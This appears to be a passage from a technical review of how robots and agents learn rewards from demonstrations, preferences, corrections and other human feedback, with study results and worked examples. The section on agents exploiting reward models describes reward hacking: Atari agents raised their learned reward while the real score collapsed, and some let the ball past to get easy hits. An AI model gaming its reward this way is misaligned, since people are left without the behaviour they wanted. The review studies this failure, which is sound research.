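Jeon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without fixing the order. In simulated grid worlds, their learner could request either a demonstration or a comparison in each of 10 rounds, and picked whichever it expected to rule out more reward functions. Demonstrations were better early on, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later. Using both led to better behaviour in new grid worlds than demonstrations alone, and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. Unlike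 in DemPref, the learner could choose the start and goal of each demonstration. The simulated people also made no mistakes, so the test measures how much information each source can hold, not how well people can supply it.

### A test with 15 people and a real arm

Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref with the 15 people described in the first section, who had trouble steering the Fetch arm. Six had experience in robotics. Each person trained the arm twice, once using inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, without iterated correction. The order varied. The researchers chose these numbers so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated person.

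A reinforcement learning program used each learned reward to work out how the arm should move. Participants then watched the real arm make three attempts with each reward. The test scenes differed from the training scene, to check that the robot had learned more than a single movement.

Participants rated the DemPref robot significantly higher for accomplishing the task. They also favoured DemPref when asked which robot did the task better and which they would rather use for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for each question). If there were no real difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 2 percent of the time.

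Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though it required one demonstration instead of five. Several complained about waiting for the program to generate questions, which took about 45 seconds each, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions. One participant also found it hard to tell what difference the two trajectories were meant to show.

The robot trained only on demonstrations did worse than the researchers had expected. In many cases, it did not try to reach the goal. The learned reward often put too much weight on avoiding the box. This did little harm in the training scene, but in one of the test scenes the box stood closer to the arm. The penalty for going near it then outweighed the reward for reaching the goal, so the arm stayed away.

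Palan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to demonstrations from a single scene, which left the trade-off between avoiding the box and reaching the goal poorly determined. They expect that more varied scenes and better features would help. The missing denominator is another possible cause. If the comparison system used the same shortened formula as DemPref's first step, and its features were plain distances, demonstrations that kept well clear of the box would have inflated the weight on avoiding it and weakened the evidence that the arm should approach the goal. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not give the comparison system's exact formula.

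In the user study, people got a better robot from one demonstration and 15 questions than from five demonstrations. No condition used questions alone, so we can't tell how much the single demonstration contributed. The evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes only from simulated people, whose demonstrations were computed by a program. The human participants' demonstrations were probably worse, and poor demonstrations caused the trouble in the Fetch simulation.

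### Where the method stops working

If the designer's list of features leaves out something the person cares about, such as the arm's speed, asking more questions can make the learned reward worse. Suppose the lower of the two trajectories in each question is also the slower one. A person who likes slow movements will keep choosing the low ones, and each answer will make the robot more certain that the person cares about height. Mehta and Losey call tasks that the programmed features don't cover "unexpected", and they designed their neural-network method partly to handle them.

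The method also suits only small problems. The tasks above had three or four weights, and the largest in the order experiment had six. Bıyık writes that this kind of Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, which in practice restricts it to simple reward functions. Training a neural network by gradient descent avoids this limit, but it usually produces a single best guess instead of a probability distribution over possible reward functions, so the robot loses its measure of uncertainty.

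The simulated people in most of these tests also made only the random mistakes that the learner's formula assumes, so real people may benefit less from the method. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that too many imprecise demonstrations can worsen DemPref's results, and they leave open how many to collect and how to tell which ones help.

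## How does the robot decide what to ask, and when to stop?

Once DemPref has its demonstrations, what it learns depends on which trajectories it shows the person. A robot arm can move in countless ways, and most pairs of movements would teach the robot little about the reward. The robot therefore scores many candidate questions under its current belief and asks the highest-scoring one. The 2019 version of DemPref scored them by volume removal, which the later version replaced with information gain.

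### Volume removal and its flaw

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal to choose questions in 2017. Multiplying the robot's beliefs by the probability of an answer leaves a total below 1, so the robot rescales them. The volume removed is the amount lost before rescaling. If P(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the robot's belief, then:

expected volume removed = 1 − Σ P(q)²

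With two options, a question gets the highest possible score, 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. This seems sensible, because the robot learns nothing from an answer it can already predict.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible volume-removal score. The person has no basis for choosing, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 under every reward. Either answer therefore halves the robot's belief in every set of reward weights. This removes half the volume, but rescaling returns the belief to what it was before the question.

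Asking about two nearly identical trajectories causes almost the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would halve the range if people could answer reliably, but nobody can feel the difference.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how many bits of uncertainty about the reward an answer will remove on average. It can also be written as a difference:

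information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about it

Both terms are entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an answer is 1 bit when the odds are 50/50, 0.29 bits when they are 95/5, and zero when the answer is certain. The robot's uncertainty is the entropy of the answer probabilities after they are averaged over its belief about the reward. The person knows their own reward but still answers with some noise, so their uncertainty is the entropy of the answer for a given reward, averaged over the rewards that the robot considers possible.

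Suppose the robot considers two rewards, X and Y, equally likely. The table compares four questions. The second is the choice between trajectories C and B from the first section, with X as the cautious weights and Y as the low weights.

| Question | Picks the first option under X | Picks the first option under Y | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
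| C or B | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| Clear choice under both rewards | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Clear choice under X only | 95% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.21 bits |

For the third question, the robot cannot predict the answer at all, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The person's uncertainty is 0.29 bits under either reward, which leaves a gain of 0.71 bits. Volume removal gives this question the same score as the identical options. It also ranks the identical options above the fourth question, even though the robot would learn something from the fourth.

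Subtracting the person's uncertainty favours questions that are easy to answer, so the robot needs no separate rule for ease. A question counts as easy here if the rewards of the two trajectories are far apart compared with the noise in the model of the person. This measure does not account for how long the trajectories take to watch or how hard they are to follow.

The program estimates both scores from the same sample of weights, with about the same amount of computation. Greedy volume removal has a theoretical advantage, because it is guaranteed to remove a reasonable share of the volume that the best sequence of questions could remove. But Bıyık and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies to the volume before rescaling, so we can infer little from it about how well the robot learns.

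### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: Driver, the Fetch arm, Tosser (throwing an object into baskets) and a simple control problem. For each task they ran 100 simulations with randomly drawn reward functions. To save time, the program chose from 500,000 questions generated in advance.

The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

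The researchers repeated the test with a third possible answer, "about equal". In their model, a person who sees two identical trajectories gives this answer 46 percent of the time. The three answers are then not equally likely, so identical options no longer get the highest possible volume removal score. The extra answer helped volume removal considerably, but information gain still did better. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, since the robot learned more slowly on three of the four tasks when it discarded them.

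Fifteen people then tried Driver and Tosser in simulation, and 12 tried the real Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, 15 chosen using each score, without knowing which score was used for which question. They rated the information gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. On Driver and Tosser, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart among these questions, but the difference on the Fetch arm was not significant.

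At the end of the Driver and Tosser tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward. On average, they preferred the trajectory for the reward learned with information gain. This is better evidence than the simulations because it comes from real people.

### Informative questions can mislead people

A question can be informative and easy to answer but still give the wrong impression of what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Here's What I've Learned*, argue that people may find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. The formula helps explain why, since only the difference between two trajectories affects the answer, so the score ignores whatever they have in common. A robot arm that has already learned to stay low might ask about the box by showing two high movements, and a person watching could reasonably conclude that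 it has learned nothing about height.

Habibian and colleagues therefore want a robot's questions to reveal what it has learned as well as gather information. The robot may then get less information from each answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge the objection as a limitation of their method.

The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines such explanations with a change to the robot's starting belief. Its premise is that people cannot attend to everything while giving a demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it gets to a bystander. A belief based on that demonstration will put a misleading weight on distance from the bystander, and the robot will waste its early questions correcting that weight.

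The method sorts the features into three groups: well taught, poorly taught, and irrelevant to the task. It detects the poorly taught features from the variation across demonstrations, and uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically leads the robot to ask about them.

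Merker and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, with 20 combinations of poorly taught features. The robot's chosen trajectories earned 13.0 percent more reward after five questions, and 11.3 percent more after ten, than when it chose questions by information gain from the usual starting belief. When the method misclassified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and began at a disadvantage.

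Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the new starting belief and with and without an explanation naming the feature in doubt. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. However, people did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference for having explanations.

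One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Simulations showed that if people consider only that feature, their answers contain no information about how to balance it against the rest. When one feature was poorly taught, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

The study also gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, which it would normally have to infer. The results therefore show what the method can achieve when the robot infers that list correctly.

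### When to stop asking

Every question takes up some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues assign each one a penalty and subtract it from the question's information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest result, and it stops asking if even that result is negative.

The robot's best time to stop is provably when no single question is worth its cost. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a question asked later adds no more information on average than the same question asked now. No series of further questions can therefore be worth its total cost.

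This argument works for a list fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose six rewards are equally likely, four that favour a low arm and two that favour a high one, and the person never makes mistakes. The robot has three possible questions:

- whether the arm should be low or high, worth 0.92 bits
- a question that singles out two of the four low rewards, also worth 0.92 bits
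- a question that singles out one of the two high rewards, worth 0.65 bits.

If each question costs 0.94 bits, the robot stops immediately. But if it asked about height and then asked whichever other question splits the remaining group in half, it would gain 1.92 bits on average, at a total cost of 1.88 bits. Stopping loses just 0.04 bits in this example, but it shows that the rule is only approximately optimal when the robot can choose questions based on earlier answers.

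The rule also requires costs in bits, so somebody has to decide how much information a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost level using 100 simulated people. For each one, they found when the learned weights had stopped improving and calculated the cost that would have ended the questions there. They then used the average of these costs for 100 new simulated people. On all four tasks, the robot stopped when the total information minus the total cost was close to its maximum. Results were similar whether every question had the same cost or questions had a lower cost when the pair differed mainly in one feature.

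This way of setting the cost relies on knowing the true reward weights. Those weights are unknown for real people, so a designer would have to take the cost from simulations or choose it by judgement.

### Which kind of feedback to request

DemPref always asks for preferences after its demonstrations. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, instead let the robot choose between four kinds of feedback at every step: a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a binary rating, in which the person calls a single trajectory good or bad. Their method works as follows:

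1. The robot samples random trajectories from its current starting state, along with reward weights that fit the feedback so far.
2. For each kind of feedback, it finds the request with the highest information gain.
3. It divides that gain by the logarithm of the cost of that kind of feedback, and makes the request with the highest result.
4. It refits the weights to all the feedback it has received.

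Fitzgerald and colleagues describe this as maximising the ratio of information to cost, but the logarithm favours high-cost feedback much more than a plain ratio would. The table uses their example costs. Its last two columns show how many times as much information each kind of feedback must provide to match a binary rating.

| Kind of feedback | Cost | Information needed, using the logarithm | Information needed, using a plain ratio |
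|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Preference | 10 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.68 | 3 |
| Demonstration | 20 | 1.86 | 4 |

The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If these costs were in minutes and the designer converted them to seconds, a demonstration would need to provide only 1.24 times as much information as a rating to be chosen. The conversion would have no effect if the choice used a plain ratio instead.

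The costs were only examples. Merker and colleagues measured workload with a questionnaire given to two separate groups of 12 people. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for people who guided a robot arm through demonstrations and 3.8 for people who answered preference questions. Overall workload was 24.2 and 17.4, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores describe whole sessions, so they don't measure the effort each request takes, but they suggest that the ranking could depend heavily on which kind of effort a designer counts.

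Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems: estimating a list of eight numbers, controlling a simple system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. Each run had 20 requests. When it penalized all types of request equally, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences, though it occasionally asked for another demonstration in the spacecraft task. In the number-estimation problem, where demonstrations were unavailable, its first 14 to 18 requests were for corrections and the rest were for preferences.

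With the example costs, it requested more binary ratings. It requested them at the start of the control problem, in the middle of the number-estimation task, and throughout the spacecraft task.

On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref and better than methods that used only one kind of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when every request began from the same starting state. A second demonstration from the same state is likely to repeat the first, so a method does better if it can switch to another kind of feedback.

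However, the comparison with DemPref does not isolate the benefit of choosing between kinds of question, because the DemPref baseline used three demonstrations and chose its questions by volume removal, whereas INQUIRE used information gain. With equal costs, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then preferences, much as DemPref does. A fairer test would compare INQUIRE with a fixed schedule of one demonstration followed by questions chosen by information gain.

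The published formula for corrections compares each possible correction only with the robot's original trajectory, so the probabilities of all possible corrections do not add up to 1. The resulting score is not a true information gain, and comparing it with the scores for other kinds of feedback may be misleading.

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) gives more reason for caution. Callaghan, who co-wrote the INQUIRE paper, used a corrected formula and tested nine combinations of how a simulated teacher and a learner represented the reward in a pizza task. In eight of the nine, requesting only demonstrations gave a final result at least as good as choosing the kind of feedback by information gain. The largest gap was 0.90 to 0.71 (higher is better), although results varied widely between runs.

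Both sets of simulations used teachers who made no mistakes, which favours demonstrations. Fitzgerald and colleagues also used the same rationality coefficient for all four kinds of feedback, even though the effect of an error can depend heavily on the kind of feedback. A clumsy demonstration may still be roughly right, but a mistaken binary rating conveys the opposite of what the person meant.

Callaghan also ran a study in which 11 people taught the pizza and spacecraft tasks, with 10 requests per session. Generating new spacecraft trajectories took minutes, so the learner chose from a stored set of 2,200. In the earlier simulations, it had almost always requested demonstrations for the spacecraft task. With the stored set, it requested a similar mixture of feedback types in the study and in simulations. The apparent value of each type therefore depends on which trajectories the learner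 considers, as well as on the person and the task.

One of the two learners in the study got worse at the spacecraft task as the session went on, after switching from corrections to preferences. Callaghan suggests that people's answers to its preference questions may have been hard to learn from. The study did not compare choosing the kind of feedback with following a fixed schedule, so it cannot show whether choosing helped.

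### What a teacher who knows the reward would choose

INQUIRE chooses the kind of request but not the state it starts from. Larian and colleagues show how much the situation can matter. They study machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the true reward looks for a small set of feedback that will teach the learner that reward. A robot that does not know the reward cannot select feedback this way, but the results indicate how efficient well-chosen feedback could be.

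Even unlimited feedback in one environment can provably leave the reward ambiguous. If a room contains no box, for example, the robot can't learn how much the person cares about distance from a box by asking about trajectories in that room, because none of them differ in that respect. The person has to give feedback in an environment that has one.

HSCOT treats each piece of feedback as one or more constraints on the reward weights. The teacher lists all the constraints that the available environments could produce, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until it has covered them all. The teacher then picks individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or stops within those environments in the same way.

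Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, 10 of which they kept for testing. They measured how much reward the learner lost in the unseen layouts compared with the best possible behaviour. With every kind of feedback, HSCOT's loss was zero in one kind of grid and close to zero in the other. The same number of randomly chosen feedback items left larger losses. Combining demonstrations with one other kind of feedback also brought HSCOT's loss close to zero in both kinds of grid.

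Learning from demonstrations took the fewest environments, 4.9 on average with HSCOT, and learning from stops took the most, 8.9. But when the researchers picked feedback at random in the grid with lava, the learner learned more from stops than from comparisons. The stops tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava, the most important thing to avoid, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

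This suggests that a robot should choose the situation as well as the kind of feedback. The tests do not show how well a robot could do this, because HSCOT was given the true reward and error-free feedback, and was compared only with random selection. HSCOT also minimises the number of environments first and the number of feedback items second, so it counts a demonstration and a press of the stop button as equal effort for the person.

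## How do neural-network reward models learn from several kinds of feedback?

DemPref needs a designer to list the features that matter. A neural-network reward model instead learns its own features from raw observations, such as the pixels of a video game or the joint angles of a robot arm.

Researchers who train one have to decide what the demonstrations are for. They can shape the agent's behaviour, the reward, or both.

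### Atari games: imitation first, then preferences

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score, which they blacked out on the screen. Their procedure works as follows:

1. An expert game tester records between three and nine games.
2. The agent learns to imitate the expert.
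3. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
4. A neural network learns a reward from these comparisons.
5. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the learned reward. Meanwhile, the annotator compares clips of its latest play, and the network keeps learning from the answers.

The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons. The expert's games stay in the agent's training data throughout, and an extra loss keeps the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of other actions.

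The reward network takes in the screen image and outputs a reward for every step. A clip's reward is the sum over its 25 steps, and the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −Σ log P(preferred clip beats the other clip)

The annotator judges whole clips, so the network has to learn from many comparisons which moments to reward. To limit the effect of wrong answers, the researchers assume that the annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time. They replace P, the predicted probability of the annotator's answer, with 0.9·P + 0.05. This never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can add more than 3 to the loss.

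In this basic version, the demonstrations affect the agent's behaviour but not the reward, much as language-model training uses demonstrations for SFT and preferences for the reward model in RLHF. Another version also pairs each of the 1,000 clips from the initial comparisons with a random clip of the expert's play and automatically labels the expert's clip as the better one. The reward model then learns from the demonstrations too, so comparing the two versions is an early test of learning a reward from demonstrations and preferences together.

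In most experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The table gives average scores with 6,800 of these simulated comparisons. The last column is for agents trained on the demonstrations and the real score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Preferences, demonstrations and automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
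| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

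Demonstrations helped most on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In the first three, an agent that explores at random rarely reaches the interesting parts of the game, so the annotator has nothing useful to compare. On Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. But on Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, the demonstrations held the agent back.

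According to the results section, adding preferences to imitation helped on eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye, although the abstract counts only seven. On six games, even 1,133 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone. On Private Eye, adding preferences made performance much worse unless the automatic labels were included.

Those labels also helped on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They made no significant difference on most other games and hurt performance on Breakout, where the best strategy is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. The expert never did this, so the labels taught the network to favour weaker play. Learning the reward partly from demonstrations therefore helped where exploration was hard, but it also passed on the expert's limitations.

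Demonstrations took much less human time than comparisons. The full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours at the researchers' estimated rate of 750 an hour, whereas the recorded games amount to between 12 and 84 minutes of play. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, brought a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

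The researchers also hired contractors to compare clips for the basic version. Their answers led to better play than the simulated ones on Beamrider, but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not fix these problems, because the contractors were favouring different behaviour from what raises the score.

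### When the agent exploits the reward model

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the person wanted. To test for it, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original on any game, even though learning should be easier with a finished reward model. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's output kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overvalued.

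When feedback continues during training, an annotator can mark down reward hacking as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the preference labels contained errors. Demonstrations alone did not prevent hacking, since the three games where it was worst were also among those where demonstrations helped most.

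### Robot arms: comparisons with nearby alternatives

Nobody can answer thousands of questions while standing next to a robot arm. Mehta and Losey wanted a network that could learn from about six pieces of feedback, so they had to extract more training data from each one. They do this by turning all feedback into comparisons, some of which the person never made:

- A demonstration should beat smoothly deformed copies of itself.
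- A correction should beat the part of the robot's movement that it replaced, as well as deformed copies of the correction.
- A preferred trajectory should beat the trajectory that the person rejected.

Each comparison adds −log P to the loss, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. The total loss sums these terms over all three kinds of feedback, so demonstrations shape the reward directly.

The robot trains three networks on the same feedback and averages their outputs. It uses their disagreement to represent its uncertainty, in place of a probability distribution over reward functions. To choose a question, the robot calculates information gain as if one of the three networks were correct, each with equal probability. The best possible question separates one network from the other two and provides 0.92 bits of information. An optimiser then calculates the best trajectory under the learned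 reward, so the robot doesn't have to find one by trial and error next to a person.

In the first simulation, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup either low over a table or around a laptop. The measure was regret, the difference in true reward between the best possible trajectory and the robot's. Every condition used six pieces of feedback, and combining all three kinds gave significantly lower regret than using any one or two.

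Corrections alone also worked better than demonstrations alone or preferences alone. Mehta and Losey explain that the robot updated its reward after each correction, but received all the demonstrations before it started learning. Some of the apparent value of corrections may therefore come from their timing.

The full method also beat three alternatives that learn without hand-made features: behavioural cloning with human interventions; adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward that separates the person's behaviour from the robot's; and the Atari method, given two demonstrations and four preferences. The Atari method was designed for thousands of comparisons, so this test is weak evidence of how it would perform with plentiful data.

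Fifteen people then each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, with five people per task, using each of the four methods in turn. Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than AIRL and the Atari method on all three tasks, but significantly lower regret than cloning on only one. Participants rated it the best learner. They also preferred it to AIRL and the Atari method for future use, though sessions with those two took over 15 minutes instead of about 10, which may have influenced their answers.

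The details of this result are uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper by Mehta and Losey reports the same overall test statistic for what appears to be the same study, but different pairwise results. In that version, the method beat cloning on two tasks and the Atari method on one, and its advantage over AIRL was not significant (p = 0.084). Also, only the new method received all three kinds of feedback, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the loss and how much from the more varied feedback.

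Another simulation compared the network with DemPref. Each of 500 simulated people had a reward that depended on three features, and each gave one demonstration and answered 10 preference questions. DemPref had lower regret than the network when it was given all three features. When one was missing, DemPref got worse with each answer and the network overtook it. Good features are therefore still better than a learned representation when data is scarce, provided that none is missing.

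Choosing questions by information gain also worked significantly better than asking random ones in this test. The difference was not significant in the earlier version, which used 100 simulated people (p = 0.093), and this suggests that the benefit is modest.

### Separate reward models for six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from expert agents. The table lists what each network learned from.

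| Kind of feedback | Training example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one segment of behaviour | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert's segment, preferred to random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's segment, preferred to the agent's from the same starting point | Bradley-Terry |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions | Squared error |
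| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Bradley-Terry |

For ratings, the squared error is the squared difference between the score and the segment's total predicted reward. Each reward model learned from about 10,000 examples, then stayed fixed while a new agent trained on its rewards. The test covered ten environments: six tasks in which a simulated body learns to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

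Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations did better than the rest on Swimmer, a simulated swimming body. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert agents. On Swimmer and Ant, a four-legged body, agents trained on any kind of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the standard choice for RLHF, had no general advantage, but they still worked relatively well when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback.

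Descriptions succeeded partly because of how the program made them. It sorted all the states and actions into 10,000 small groups and gave the network the average true reward of each, which is close to giving it the reward function itself. People would find it hard to supply such numbers, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is difficult to collect in practice.

Descriptions were the most robust to added noise, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, possibly because it stopped the network from relying too heavily on tiny differences between similar segments.

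How closely a reward model matched the true reward did not reliably predict how well an agent would learn from it. On Ant, the agents did poorly even though the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward. On Humanoid, a two-legged body, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated only weakly with the true reward but produced nearly expert behaviour. One explanation is that a correlation averaged over all kinds of behaviour does not measure whether the reward leads an agent towards good behaviour, which is what the agent needs. Agents can also hack frozen reward models in the way that Ibarz and colleagues saw.

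Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the outputs of the six reward models. In another version, they gave less weight to a model when it was uncertain about its prediction. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running body, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, and sometimes did worse.

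Earlier trials on Half Cheetah suggest one reason. The researchers rescaled the reward models' outputs to a common range and averaged them in pairs. Every pair without corrections did better than either model alone, but including corrections, the weakest source in those trials, made the results worse. Groups of three showed the same pattern. Averaging can therefore help when every model is reasonably good, but it doesn't reliably filter out a bad one.

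### LEOPARD: feedback as an ordering

Like Mehta and Losey, Brown and colleagues fit one network to all the feedback, but they treat the feedback as a partial ordering. This is a list of which trajectories are better than which others, with some pairs left unranked. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent has done so far and failed demonstrations below it. It also uses any rankings the person has given among the demonstrations. Each preference forms a separate small ordering.

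The likelihood treats every trajectory as a choice from a set that contains itself and everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(β·R(τ)) / (exp(β·R(τ)) + Σ exp(β·R(τ′)))

The sum is over every trajectory τ′ ranked below τ in the ordering, and the learner multiplies these probabilities over all trajectories and orderings. This is the reward-rational choice formula with the choice set limited to trajectories the learner has seen.

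This example ranks a good demonstration G above the agent's own attempt A, and A above a failed demonstration F, with β set to 1. G is a choice from all three, A is a choice from A and F, and F is the only option left, so its probability is 1. The table shows the likelihood of four candidate rewards.

| Reward of G, A, F | P(G) | P(A) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
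| 2, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The second reward ranks the failed demonstration above the agent's attempt and does only slightly better than a reward that treats all three alike. The last two rewards have the right order, and the one with larger gaps fits better. Without a penalty, training would keep widening the gaps, so LEOPARD penalizes sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

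Brown and colleagues prove that if the likelihood of the rankings is above one half, the reward orders every ranked pair correctly. The likelihood is a product of one factor per pair. A pair in the wrong order would have a factor below one half, and since no other factor can exceed 1, the product would also be below one half. This condition is hard to meet in practice. A thousand factors of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004, and two contradictory answers from the same person limit the likelihood to at most one quarter.

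The formula gives every demonstration its own factor so that it compares each one with the agent's behaviour separately. If the demonstrations only had to score higher than the agent's current behaviour on the whole, the network could give an excellent demonstration a very high reward and a mediocre one a lower reward than the agent's current behaviour. That would discourage the agent from improving if it must pass through mediocre behaviour to become excellent.

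Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments with computer-generated feedback, repeating each condition 16 times. The staged baseline fits a reward to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then continues training it on preferences. Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP) is an earlier method that uses both demonstrations and preferences. The table shows the final true reward and its standard error, with each baseline at its best setting for each environment.

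| Environment | LEOPARD | Demonstrations, then preferences | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 ± 386 | 1,540 ± 374 | 25 ± 226 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 ± 116 | 1 ± 163 | −172 ± 74 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 ± 50 | −1,720 ± 548 | −684 ± 32 |
| Ant | 2,630 ± 322 | −766 ± 216 | 150 ± 131 |

The Cliff Walking averages leave out runs in which the agent kept falling off the cliff. This removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the staged baseline's, so the averages overstate the baseline's performance more than LEOPARD's.

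These large gaps reflect more than the benefit of joint learning. With demonstrations as the only feedback, LEOPARD already scored 5,020 on Half Cheetah and 3,000 on Ant, against 1,790 and 1,780 for the best setting of inverse reinforcement learning. Much of its lead must therefore come from the loss, other training details and the rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use.

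The staged baseline was also weak. On Ant, inverse reinforcement learning scored 1,780 with demonstrations alone, but −766 when half of them were replaced by preferences in a later stage. On Cliff Walking, its score fell from 849 to 1. These drops fit Brown and colleagues' concern that the second stage can erase what was learned in the first. But the second stage could also have been badly tuned, and better tuning might have preserved more.

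The researchers then varied the mix of preferences and demonstrations while keeping the total amount of feedback roughly constant. An equal mix, for example, used half as many preferences as the preference-only tests and half as many demonstrations as the demonstration-only tests.

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
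| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

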